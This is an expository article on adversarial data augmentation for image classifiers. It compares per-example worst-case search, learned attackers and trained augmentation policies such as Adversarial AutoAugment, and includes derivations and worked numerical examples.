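# Learned attackers and adversarial augmentation policies as a way to find worst-case transformations

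## Finding the hardest transformation, image by image or with a trained network

An image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures. Classifiers that do well on ordinary test photographs often fail on photographs with a slight rotation, a colour shift or added noise, even though a person would still give them the same labels. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which an attacking procedure searches the allowed versions of each training image for the one on which the classifier does worst, and the classifier then learns from that version.

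Searching for the hardest transformation of each image takes most of the computation. The search has to be repeated because the classifier changes with every training step, so a rotation that was hard earlier may now be easy. Some researchers therefore train a second network, called a learned attacker, on many images so that it can propose hard transformations directly. Some critics argue that only a separate search on each image gets near the worst case. Others prefer random transformations, which vary a great deal and take almost no computation, and argue that they serve the classifier just as well. Much of the dispute depends on how close learned attackers come to the true worst case, and on whether they converge on a few narrow kinds of transformation.

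### The objective and why it is hard to solve

Write $T(x;p)$ for the image $x$ after a transformation with parameters $p$. For a rotation, $p$ is an angle; for a rotation combined with a shift, $p$ is an angle and two distances. The allowed values of $p$ form a set $P$, and the transformation set of $x$ consists of all the versions $T(x;p)$ with $p$ in $P$. Let $f_w$ be the classifier with weights $w$, and let $\ell$ be its loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label $y$. Adversarial training then solves

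$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in P}\; \ell\big(f_w(T(x;p)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes adversarial training as a min-max problem for small changes to individual pixels. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applies the same form to rotations and translations. The outer minimization trains the classifier as usual, and the inner maximization searches for the allowed transformation that raises the loss most. If the loss is small even at the maximum, no allowed transformation fools the classifier. But a search that misses the maximum gives a low training loss on images that are still vulnerable.

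The loss usually has many peaks over $P$, so gradient ascent can stop at a low one. As an image rotates, all its pixels change together, and its edges and textures move in and out of line with the patterns the classifier responds to, so the loss rises and falls. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift and found many low local maxima. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where a gradient method has nothing to follow. Gradient ascent had worked much better in pixel space. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so it hardly mattered which one it found. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the small number of transformation parameters. That seems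 intuitively right, because with thousands of pixels free to change, some direction probably still increases the loss, whereas a single angle can only grow or shrink, and both may lower the loss.

Some image operations have no usable gradient. Solarizing, for example, inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold. Pixel values are whole numbers, so moving the threshold from 100.2 to 100.3 changes nothing, while moving it past 101 may flip many pixels at once. The derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists. The same is true of posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) and *FreeAugment* (2024) learn augmentations by gradient descent, and both handle these operations with a straight-through estimate, which applies the real operation in the forward pass and uses a made-up derivative in the backward pass. In *FreeAugment* that derivative is 1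 for every pixel. By the chain rule, the gradient for the magnitude is then the sum of the loss gradients over all pixels, which measures whether brightening the whole picture would raise the loss. It doesn't measure what solarizing does to that particular picture. The choice between operations, such as rotating or posterizing, is also discrete, and *DADA* (2020) replaces it during training with a smooth random approximation called Gumbel-Softmax.

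### Searching separately on each image

Per-example optimization solves the inner maximization separately for each image. It can use gradient ascent, which starts from random parameters, repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the loss, and returns them to $P$ whenever they leave it. It can also use grid search, which runs the classifier at evenly spaced parameter values and keeps the worst result. A third option, worst-of-$k$, draws $k$ random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. As $k$ grows, this approaches an exhaustive search.

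Rugged loss surfaces strongly affect how these methods rank. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width. The classifier labelled 92.62% of the untouched test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.69% under 200 steps of gradient ascent, 20.13% under ten random draws per image, and 2.80% under a grid of 775 transformations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that the grid finds the most failures. Gradient ascent uses the most information about the classifier but found the fewest failures, so testing with it alone would have made this classifier look fairly robust.

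The grid's drawback is the amount of computation it requires. One round of training on 75,000 images would need 58 million passes through the classifier, and each new parameter multiplies that count. With 31 values for each of five parameters, there are 28.6 million combinations per image. Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 for training instead, and even that made training about six times slower.

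### Three forms of learned attacker

A learned attacker does its searching in advance, during training. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that when a system must solve many similar optimization problems, a network can learn to predict their solutions, which spreads (or amortizes) the computation across them. In one example, from a model that compresses images, a trained network predicted solutions to 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds.

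The simplest attacker is a single probability distribution $\pi_\phi(p)$ over transformations, with trainable parameters $\phi$. It samples a random transformation for each image, independently of the image's content. Such an input-independent attacker can learn that large rotations are generally harder than small ones, but not that a particular photograph is hard only when it tilts to the left. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy network of this kind against a classifier.

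An input-conditioned attacker is a map $p = g_\phi(x)$ from the image to the parameters, or to a distribution over them. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) introduced an early pixel-based version, a network that takes an image and returns an altered one that the classifier mislabels, in one pass and with no further access to the classifier. An attacker over transformations instead returns an angle and a shift. Amos calls such maps fully amortized and expects them to work best when the solution changes predictably with the input. The hardest rotation may not change predictably. If an image is almost equally hard at −30 and +30 degrees, slightly changing a few pixels can move the hardest angle from one end of the range to the other, and a smooth network will have trouble following that jump.

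A learned search procedure keeps consulting the classifier while it attacks. The trained part may supply a starting point $p_0$, after which a few ordinary gradient steps

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha\,\nabla_p\, \ell\big(f_w(T(x;p_t)),\,y\big)$$

do the rest ($\alpha$ is the step size); or a network may replace the update rule itself and decide each step from the gradients so far. Amos calls this semi-amortized. Training runs through the whole sequence of steps, so the attacker can learn starting points from which a short climb ends high, which is just what gradient ascent from a random start lacks. In exchange every image costs several extra passes through the classifier, and exact training requires second derivatives of the loss.

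Any of these attackers needs a training signal. One option is to run a slow search on a sample of images and train the attacker to reproduce the answers, but Amos warns that such regression can fail when a problem has more than one solution. For example, if half of a group of similar images are hardest to classify when rotated by −30 degrees and half when rotated by +30, the prediction with the least squared error is 0 degrees, which is probably the easiest angle. The other option is to train the attacker directly on the classifier's loss. By the chain rule, the update combines the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\phi$. This method handles ties, since either answer gives a high loss, but it needs a gradient through the transformation and can get stuck on the same local maxima that stop per-example ascent. Amos hypothesizes that it works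 best where gradient ascent would succeed anyway, but allows for exceptions in which the attacker escapes a poor maximum because it has learned from other images. Rotations would be a good test of whether this happens.

### What an attacker loses by ignoring the image

The forms of attacker differ in where the average over images stands relative to the maximum over transformations. Write $L(x,p)$ for the classifier's loss on $T(x;p)$. Then

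$$\max_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,p)\big]\;\le\;\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,g(x))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{p} L(x,p)\big].$$

The left side uses one transformation for all images, while the middle uses a map $g$ to pick one for each image. The left cannot exceed the middle because a map may send every image to the same $p$. The middle cannot exceed the right because the transformation $g$ picks for an image is one of the candidates in that image's maximum. If $g$ can be any function, the middle and the right are equal, since $g$ can return each image's hardest transformation; a real network of limited size will usually fall short of that. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, write the objective of input-independent attackers with the maximum outside the average, as on the left. Mądry and colleagues put it inside, as on the right.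 Both are min-max problems, but a classifier trained on one may be far from solving the other.

Two images and three angles are enough to show how much this can matter.

| Angle | Loss on image A | Loss on image B | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0° | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +30° | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 3.0 means the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0.2 means about 82%. Searching each image separately finds −30 degrees for A and +30 for B, with a mean loss of 3.0. A map that can distinguish the two images also reaches 3.0. An input-independent attacker reaches at most 1.7, because each extreme angle is hard for one image and easy for the other.

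Now take an opponent with no training at all. A single random angle gives an expected loss of (3.0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 1.2 on either image, well below the trained attacker. Give it two independent tries per image and let it keep the worse. The chance that at least one try lands on the angle with loss 3.0 is 5/9; the chance that the worse of the two has loss 0.4 is 3/9, and 1/9 remains for 0.2. The expected loss is

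$$\tfrac{5}{9}(3.0)+\tfrac{3}{9}(0.4)+\tfrac{1}{9}(0.2)\approx 1.82.$$

Two random tries per image thus beat the best possible attacker that ignores the image. However, the example is contrived to favor random search. If both images were hardest at −30 degrees, an attacker that ignores the image would find the full maximum for both, and random search would seem wasteful. The result depends on how much the hardest transformation varies between images, which has to be measured.

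The natural yardstick is the amortization gap, the mean loss that ideal per-example search finds minus the mean loss that the learned attacker finds. For an input-conditioned attacker it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p L(x,p)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,g_\phi(x))\big].$$

For an input-independent attacker, the second term is the average loss over draws from $\pi_\phi$. In the two-image example, the best input-independent attacker has a gap of 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3, which further training cannot shrink. A poorly trained attacker would have a larger gap.

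The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). The paper studied models in which an encoder network predicts a probability distribution over a few hidden variables for each image, and compared these predictions with distributions optimized separately for each image. On MNIST, the encoder lost 1.34 nats (the unit of log-likelihood) through amortization. It lost 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 37.47 on a simplified CIFAR-10, where the loss was more than twice that from the limited family of distributions. A larger encoder reduced the loss on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09. The encoders were not trained as attackers, so the figures do not carry over to transformations, but they show that a network given each image as input can still do much worse than separate optimization, and that the gap can be larger on harder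 data.

Measuring the gap requires a reliable per-example search. Cremer and colleagues could run a gradient optimizer on each image until it stopped improving. That would be a mistake for rotations, because gradient ascent misses so much of the loss that an attacker with a large true gap could appear to have none. A fine grid is a much better reference when there are few enough parameters to allow one.

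### Training on reward, and why the attacker concentrates

When an operation has no gradient, the attacker can learn by trial and error. It draws transformations from its distribution, observes the resulting losses, and makes the draws with high losses more probable. REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning, does this without differentiating the transformation. Let $\bar L(p)$ be the mean loss over images under transformation $p$. The attacker's expected reward is $J(\phi)=\sum_p \pi_\phi(p)\,\bar L(p)$. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

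$$\nabla_\phi J=\sum_p \bar L(p)\,\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\bar L(p)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(p)\big].$$

The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a few draws. It only needs to differentiate its own probabilities, so the method also works with posterizing and solarizing. Zhang and colleagues train their policy network this way, and Baluja and Fischer mention it as an option for attacking a classifier whose gradients are unavailable. The estimate is noisy because a transformation can produce a high loss just by being applied to difficult images. Averaging the losses over many batches reduces the noise.

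Where does this training lead if it succeeds completely? Let $L^*$ be the highest value of $\bar L(p)$ over a finite set of transformations. For any distribution $\pi$,

$$\sum_p \pi(p)\,\bar L(p)\;\le\; L^*\sum_p\pi(p)\;=\;L^*,$$

with equality only if $\pi$ gives no probability to any $p$ whose loss is below $L^*$. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so moving a little probability from a weaker transformation to a stronger one always pays. The best attacker therefore puts everything on the maximizers. If there is only one, the attacker becomes a point mass and proposes the same transformation every time. Blaas and colleagues state this result for input-independent attackers. The same argument applies to an attacker that reads the image, with $L(x,p)$ in place of $\bar L(p)$: it may choose different transformations for different images, but for each image it has no reason to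 keep a second choice.

Concentrating on the most damaging transformation therefore maximizes the objective and is not necessarily a malfunction. In the two-image example, however, −30 and +30 degrees both have a mean loss of 1.7, so an attacker earns the same reward by using either angle alone or any mixture of the two. Starting from equal probabilities on all three angles, REINFORCE on average moves probability from 0 degrees equally to the other two. Once 0 degrees has no probability left, the average update is zero at every mixture, so sampling noise can carry the attacker toward one angle although the other is just as effective. This would be mode collapse, in which an attacker abandons attacks that still work, and it would not change the reward.

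Variety has to come from a change to the reward. The usual addition is an entropy bonus, $\lambda H(\pi)$ with $H(\pi)=-\sum_p\pi(p)\log\pi(p)$, which is zero for a point mass and largest for the uniform distribution. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, add such a term to keep each image's distribution of attacks from shrinking to a point. Over a finite set, the best distribution with the bonus is

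$$\pi(p)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\bar L(p)/\lambda\big).$$

With $\lambda=1$, the attacker in the example chooses each extreme angle 45% of the time and 0 degrees 10% of the time, and its expected loss falls from 1.7 to about 1.55. With $\lambda=0.1$, the share of 0 degrees drops below one in a million while the two extremes keep half each, so even a weak bonus makes the attacker choose exactly tied angles equally often. But a small difference in loss can outweigh a weak bonus. If the mean loss at −30 degrees were 1.8 instead of 1.7 and $\lambda$ were 0.01, the attacker would choose −30 about 22,000 times as often as +30. The amount of variety a bonus produces depends on its size relative to the differences in loss, which change as the classifier learns.

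Another way to encourage variety is to score the attacker on the worst of several draws for the same image. The expected maximum of two draws is not linear in the probabilities, so the proof above no longer applies. In the example, an attacker that always proposes −30 degrees still scores 1.7, because its second draw repeats its first. An attacker that splits its probability evenly between −30 and +30 scores 2.35, because at least one draw hits the harder angle for that image three times out of four. Two uniformly random draws, which also take two passes through the classifier per image, score only 1.82.

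## The case for a trained augmentation policy

Adversarial AutoAugment, the policy network that Zhang and colleagues train with REINFORCE, adapts an earlier system that had no attacker. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) aimed to replace hand-picked augmentations with an automatic search, and judged each augmentation policy by how well a classifier labelled new images after training with it. Zhang and colleagues kept most of this system but rewarded the policy network for making the classifier's training harder. Their argument begins with the earlier search's heavy computation and rigidity.

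### AutoAugment and the price of its search

An AutoAugment policy has five sub-policies, each a pair of image operations applied in order. The 16 available operations include shearing, rotating, inverting the colours, changing the brightness, and blanking out a square patch (Cutout). The policy also sets each operation's magnitude, from ten possible values, and its probability of being applied, from eleven. During training, each image gets one of the sub-policies at random.

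A recurrent network called the controller generates a policy one choice at a time. To score the policy, the system trains a small classifier with it from scratch and uses that classifier's accuracy on held-out validation images as the controller's reward. After about 15,000 such trials, the system combines the five best policies into a final one with 25 sub-policies, which stays fixed while the real classifier is trained.

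Training 15,000 classifiers takes a lot of computation even if each is small, so Cubuk and colleagues searched on 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they used only 6,000 images from 120 classes. The ImageNet search still took about 15,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

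AutoAugment's search found a policy that outperformed the average random one. Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common benchmark network in augmentation papers, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.9% with standard crops and flips, 3.1% with Cutout added, and 2.6% with the AutoAugment policy on top. Fully random policies from the same search space averaged 3.1%, no better than Cutout alone.

### Why train the policy alongside the classifier

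Zhang and colleagues' first objection to a fixed policy is that, late in training, the classifier has seen more or less everything the policy can produce and begins to overfit. Cubuk and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers for 270 epochs (passes over the training set), so each image went through each of the 25 sub-policies about 11 times. In their 1,800-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the number was 72. Random crops and flips still add some variety to these repetitions.

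They also doubt that a policy found with a small classifier on a small fraction of the data is the best one for a large classifier on all of it. They consider the search wasteful because each reward requires a nearly complete training run, after which the search discards the trained classifier.

Their remedy is to train the controller and the real classifier together, with the classifier's training loss as the controller's reward. Training computes this loss anyway, so the reward adds almost no computation. The reward also changes as the classifier improves. Once the classifier is accurate on strong rotations, they produce a lower reward, which favors other transformations. The harder examples should push the classifier toward features that survive the transformations.

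A stronger fixed rule seems to keep challenging the classifier for longer. In *Ctrl-A*, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with TrivialAugment, a fixed rule that applies one random operation to each image. They measured the ratio of the loss on augmented training images to the loss on untouched validation images. Without Cutout, the ratio ended at about 0.75, so the training images had become easier than new ones and the classifier was slightly overfitting. With the usual Cutout patch, which covers part of each image with a blank square, the ratio ended at about 2. The objection is right about weak fixed rules, but in this experiment adding Cutout kept training hard to the end.

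### One epoch, step by step

Adversarial AutoAugment keeps AutoAugment's 16 operations and ten magnitudes but drops the probabilities, because the effect of an operation applied only some of the time takes several epochs to measure, and the controller has to learn faster than that. With five sub-policies of two operations each, there are $(16\times 10)^{10}\approx 1.1\times 10^{22}$ possible policies.

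The controller is a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, with 100 hidden units. It makes 20 choices in sequence, an operation and a magnitude for each of the ten slots, and each choice becomes an input for the next. The probability of a whole policy is the product of its choices' probabilities, so

$$\log p_m=\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log \pi_\theta\big(c_j\mid c_1,\dots,c_{j-1}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $c_j$ for the $j$-th choice. One epoch then runs as follows.

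1. The controller samples $M=8$ policies.
2. For each mini-batch of $N$ images, the system makes eight copies and transforms each copy with a different policy. Within a copy, every image gets one of that policy's five sub-policies at random.
3. The classifier takes one gradient step on the average loss over all $N\cdot M$ images. On ImageNet this means 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 images per step.
4. The system keeps a running average of the loss under each policy, which gives eight numbers at the end of the epoch.
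5. It normalizes these numbers against one another to get $\tilde L_1,\dots,\tilde L_8$ and updates the controller once, with step size $\beta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde L_m\,\nabla_\theta\log p_m.$$

All eight policies get the same images and the same sequence of classifiers, so difficult images don't add noise to REINFORCE.

One of two further settings meant to restrain the attacker is an entropy penalty against settling too quickly, with a weight of 0.00001. This weight is so small that the penalty can hardly stop the controller from concentrating. A uniform distribution over $1.1\times10^{22}$ policies has an entropy of about 51 nats, so the controller can gain at most about 0.0005 by staying varied, whereas the normalized losses typically differ by around 1.

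The other setting, a deliberately moderate range of magnitudes, probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues introduce it so that adversarial training converges. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a large vertical shift, which may move the object out of the frame so that the label no longer fits the picture. Such a picture usually has a very high loss, so an attacker with no limits would learn to produce it. AutoAugment's controller learns to avoid policies that ruin images because they lower validation accuracy, but with a loss reward, people have to decide beforehand how strong the attack may be.

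### A single update in numbers

Suppose that there are only three policies and that their average losses over an epoch are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.374. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\tilde L=(1.34,\;-0.27,\;-1.07).$$

For example, the first of the 20 choices might be rotation in policy A, posterizing in B and brightness in C, with all 16 operations equally likely at 6.25%. The controller computes these probabilities from 16 scores with a softmax, so the gradient of $\log\pi$ is $1-\tfrac1{16}$ with respect to the chosen operation's score and $-\tfrac1{16}$ with respect to every other score. Because the normalized losses sum to zero, the $\tfrac1{16}$ terms cancel across the three policies, and the scores change by $+0.45\beta$ for rotation, $-0.09\beta$ for posterizing and $-0.36\beta$ for brightness.

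| First operation | Policy's loss | Normalized | Probability before | Probability after ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2.0 | 1.34 | 6.25% | 9.7% |
| Posterizing | 1.4 | −0.27 | 6.25% | 5.7% |
| Brightness | 1.1 | −1.07 | 6.25% | 4.3% |
| Each of the other 13 | – | – | 6.25% | 6.2% |

The example uses a far larger step size than a real update, to make the effect visible, and changes the scores directly, whereas a real update changes the LSTM's weights. It also shows two weaknesses of the signal. First, policy A's nine other operations all get the same credit as the rotation, including any that made the images easier. Separating their effects takes many epochs of sampling. Second, normalization removes the size of the differences between losses, so losses of 1.505, 1.499 and 1.496 would produce exactly the same update as in the example, even though the three policies would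 be almost equally hard.

The controller has few epochs in which to learn. It gets 200 updates while Wide-ResNet-28-10 trains on CIFAR-10 and 120 on ImageNet, so it tries 1,600 policies on CIFAR-10 and 960 on ImageNet, compared with AutoAugment's 15,000. Its optimizer, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. That rate starts at 0.00035, which adds up to roughly 0.04 per weight over 120 updates. Small changes can combine across 100 hidden units, so the probabilities can still move, but they probably won't move very far.

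Zhang and colleagues' observations fit this. Strong magnitudes became more common as training went on, and the controller chose more shifts and rotations than AutoAugment, which favoured colour changes. Weak magnitudes still made up a considerable share at the end, which they take as a sign that the controller doesn't simply ruin the images. But a controller that had fully maximized its reward would choose only the hardest policies, so the remaining variety also suggests that this one was far from doing so. Blaas and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from an exhaustive search.

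### Accuracy and computing cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They averaged their own results over five runs and took most of the CIFAR figures for other methods from earlier papers. In a separate experiment, they recorded the policies as they changed during a ResNet-50 run on ImageNet and used them to train other classifiers. The figures below are percentages of misclassified test images.

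| Classifier and dataset | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment | Policies recorded from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.87 | 2.68 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-10 | 2.67 | 1.48 | 1.36 | – |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.80 | 17.09 | 15.49 | 16.48 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.69 | 22.37 | 20.60 | – |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 21.52 | 20.00 | 18.68 | 19.05 |

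The method beats AutoAugment in every row, but the margin varies widely. For Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the gain is 0.78 percentage points, or 78 of the 10,000 test images. For PyramidNet, the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison, the gain is 12 images. The 0.78-point gain may be slightly overstated, since Zhang and colleagues chose $M=8$ using the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of the same Wide-ResNet.

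Recorded policies do worse than policies trained alongside the classifier, and the gap is larger when the dataset changes too. On ResNet-200, recorded policies keep 0.95 points of the 1.32-point gain over AutoAugment, while on CIFAR-10 they keep only 0.23 of 0.78 points. They still beat AutoAugment wherever the table allows a comparison, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned policies transfer well across datasets and architectures. The policies may not be the only cause of the drop, because the paper describes the transfer runs as regular training. If these runs did not use the eight copies of each batch, smaller batches explain part of the drop.

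All of these tests use untransformed images, so they show that the trained policy helps a classifier generalize, but not how well that classifier would withstand the hardest rotation or colour shift of each image.

Reusing the training loss means the search adds almost no compute, but training on eight augmented copies of each batch takes eight times as much compute. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues count 1,280 GPU-hours in total, compared with 15,160 for AutoAugment (15,000 for the search and 160 for training the classifier). They estimate that elapsed time falls from eleven days to one.

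This comparison counts a complete search for a single classifier. AutoAugment's search only has to be run once, and Cubuk and colleagues found that their ImageNet policy also worked on other datasets. It reduced the error on a dataset of car models, for instance, from 6.4% to 5.2%. For $n$ classifiers, AutoAugment takes $15{,}000+160n$ GPU-hours and the adversarial method takes $1{,}280n$, so AutoAugment uses less compute from the fourteenth classifier onward. Someone who downloads the published policy uses 160 GPU-hours, compared with 1,280 for the adversarial method. The adversarial method takes less compute for those who need a policy of their own. For everyone else, whether its accuracy is worth the extra compute depends on what the attacker contributes.

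### Where the ImageNet gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues separated the ingredients by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet in four ways.

| Augmentation | Copies of each batch | Learning-rate schedule | Error (%) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | step | 23.69 | – |
| Standard | 8 | cosine | 22.70 | 0.99 |
| Random policies | 8 | cosine | 21.68 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial policies | 8 | cosine | 20.60 | 1.08 |

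The total gain of 3.09 points splits into three almost equal parts. The first comes from larger batches and a smoother learning-rate schedule, which changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The second comes from random policies that keep changing, and the third from letting the controller choose the policies. So about two thirds of the improvement requires no attacker. Random policies with eight copies already do better than AutoAugment's 22.37%, although AutoAugment was not run with eight copies.

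The remaining 1.08 points are still the best evidence in the paper for a trained attacker. They are about seven times the reported spread of ±0.15, and the two runs share the same batch size and schedule. But the controller shifted toward stronger transformations as training progressed, whereas random policies presumably had the same average strength throughout. The ablation has no run with random operations and a gradual, preset increase in strength, so it can't show whether the choice of operations matters or whether making everything harder over time is enough. It also covers only ImageNet, so it doesn't break down the larger relative gain on CIFAR-10.

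The controller doesn't receive images in any of these runs. Its only inputs are its own earlier choices, and it learns about the classifier through eight numbers per epoch. The moderate range of magnitudes is therefore more limiting than it first appears. A shift that hardly affects a bird in the centre of a photograph may move a bird near the left edge out of the frame. A range that is safe for the bird near the edge is too weak for the one in the centre, and the controller can't adjust it to the image. All input-independent attackers have this limit, and here it also restricts how strong an attack people can safely allow.

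### Rewarding validation accuracy instead

A policy can be trained alongside the classifier without an adversarial reward. *Online Hyper-parameter Learning for Auto-Augmentation Strategy* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) keeps AutoAugment's goal of higher validation accuracy but drops its thousands of separate training runs. The policy is a single probability distribution over 1,296 pairs of operations. Several copies of the classifier, eight on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, start from the same weights and train for a short stretch, each with its own random draws from the distribution. After measuring each copy's accuracy on held-out images, the method uses REINFORCE to raise the probability of the pairs drawn by the more accurate copies, and all copies continue from the weights of the best one.

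A loss reward favours transformations that make objects unrecognizable, even though a classifier trained on them learns little and does worse on validation images. A validation reward can filter out these hard but useless transformations, as colour inversion on CIFAR-10 shows. Cubuk and colleagues found it in almost none of their successful policies for that dataset. Lin and colleagues' distribution excluded it for CIFAR-10 but gave it a high probability for ImageNet.

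Validation accuracy is a much weaker signal. Lin and colleagues measure it on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, where an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. That may well exceed the true difference between copies after a short stretch of training. Using the same images for every copy cancels some of this noise, but each copy still gets only one accuracy figure for all the operations it sampled. The adversarial controller gets an average loss over the whole training set for each of its policies and needs no held-out images.

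With this method, Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached an error of 2.61% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 reached 21.07% on ImageNet. Adversarial AutoAugment did better on both, at 1.90% and 20.60%. However, the ImageNet ranking reverses when each method is compared with its own paper's baseline. Lin and colleagues improve on a baseline of 24.70% by 3.63 points, while Adversarial AutoAugment improves on its baseline by 3.09. The training setups differ in too many ways for either comparison to settle which reward is better. The two methods also don't differ much in computation. The ImageNet run of Lin and colleagues processes about 0.77 billion training images and the adversarial one about 1.2 billion, while AutoAugment's search processes 18 billion, though with a smaller network. Both methods need less computation than AutoAugment mainly because they train the policy and classifier together, which either reward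 allows.

### Later alternatives and successors

Later work still adapts augmentation during training, but much of it does so without a trained attacker. *LatentAugment* (Kuriyama, 2023) draws a few random policies for each image, computes the loss under each one, and gives those with higher loss more weight in the classifier's update. With six policies per image, Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 98.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.1% for Adversarial AutoAugment. Kuriyama reports that LatentAugment needs 4.7 times as much training computation as RandAugment, a simple random rule, while Adversarial AutoAugment needs 8 times as much. The difference in accuracy is small, but LatentAugment did at least as well with less computation and no trained attacker, which weakens the case for training one.

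Christensen and colleagues regulate difficulty to address policies that lose their effect. Every five epochs, their system measures how much each operation lowers accuracy on validation images and sets that operation's maximum strength accordingly. It then makes all operations stronger or weaker to keep the training loss at about twice the validation loss. This did not improve accuracy in the usual CIFAR-10 setup, where it reached 97.53% against 97.60% for TrivialAugment. It reached 98.20% against TrivialAugment's 97.89% after they removed Cutout, trained for 500 epochs instead of 200 and made a few other changes.

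In the longer setup, a fixed random rule comes within about 0.2 points of Adversarial AutoAugment's 98.1%. Adversarial AutoAugment trained its classifier for 200 epochs with eight copies of each image, or 1,600 versions per image, while AutoAugment's figure comes from training without the extra copies. Training on more variants may therefore account for a good part of the adversarial method's lead on CIFAR-10, where no ablation rules this out.

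Two other recent methods choose augmentations by criteria other than the highest loss. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores the complexity of each training image and adjusts its augmentation to match, without search. It reports 78.31% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, below the 79.40% of Zhang and colleagues, though the training setups may differ. *ActiveAugment* (2026) scores candidate versions of an image by how informative the classifier's prediction is and how far the image's internal representation moves. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) criticizes this whole line of work, including adversarial policies, because every method searches a fixed list of operations. An attacker can therefore find only the worst case among combinations of the listed operations.

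A direct successor from 2026 keeps both the adversarial reward and REINFORCE. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, train a network to locate seedlings in field photographs with glare and deep shadow. They criticize earlier policies, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, for treating all images alike, and their own policy network reads each photograph. The reward is the detector's loss minus a penalty for structural change to the image:

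$$R=\mathcal L_{\text{det}}-10\,\big(1-\text{SSIM}\big),$$

where SSIM is a standard measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. It tolerates moderate changes in lighting but drops when a transformation destroys the shapes of the plants.

Their ablation resembles the ImageNet one but shows a smaller benefit from the attacker. Average precision, a detection score out of 100, was 90.7 without augmentation and 90.9 with a policy network trained on random rewards. Rewarding the policy for increasing the detector's loss raised it to 91.0, and adding the penalty raised it to 91.6. The 0.1 gain from the loss reward alone is too small to mean much on 447 test images, especially as the table gives no error margins. The penalty added six times as much, but its form mattered, since a penalty on pixel-by-pixel differences reached only 91.1. The policy also raised training time from 0.78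 to 3.06 hours. In Adversarial AutoAugment, the preset range of magnitudes serves the same purpose as this penalty. Zhang and colleagues never varied that range, so their 1.08 points reflect the combined effect of the attacker and the limits on it.

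## The case for attackers that look at each input

Lee and colleagues' policy for garlic seedlings takes each photograph as input before choosing a transformation. The main argument for building attackers this way is that the inner maximizations for different images are closely related. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, point out that at any moment in training these maximizations share the same loss, classifier and weights, and differ only in the image and its label. An attacker therefore only has to do well on this family of problems, and what it learns from one image can help with the next.

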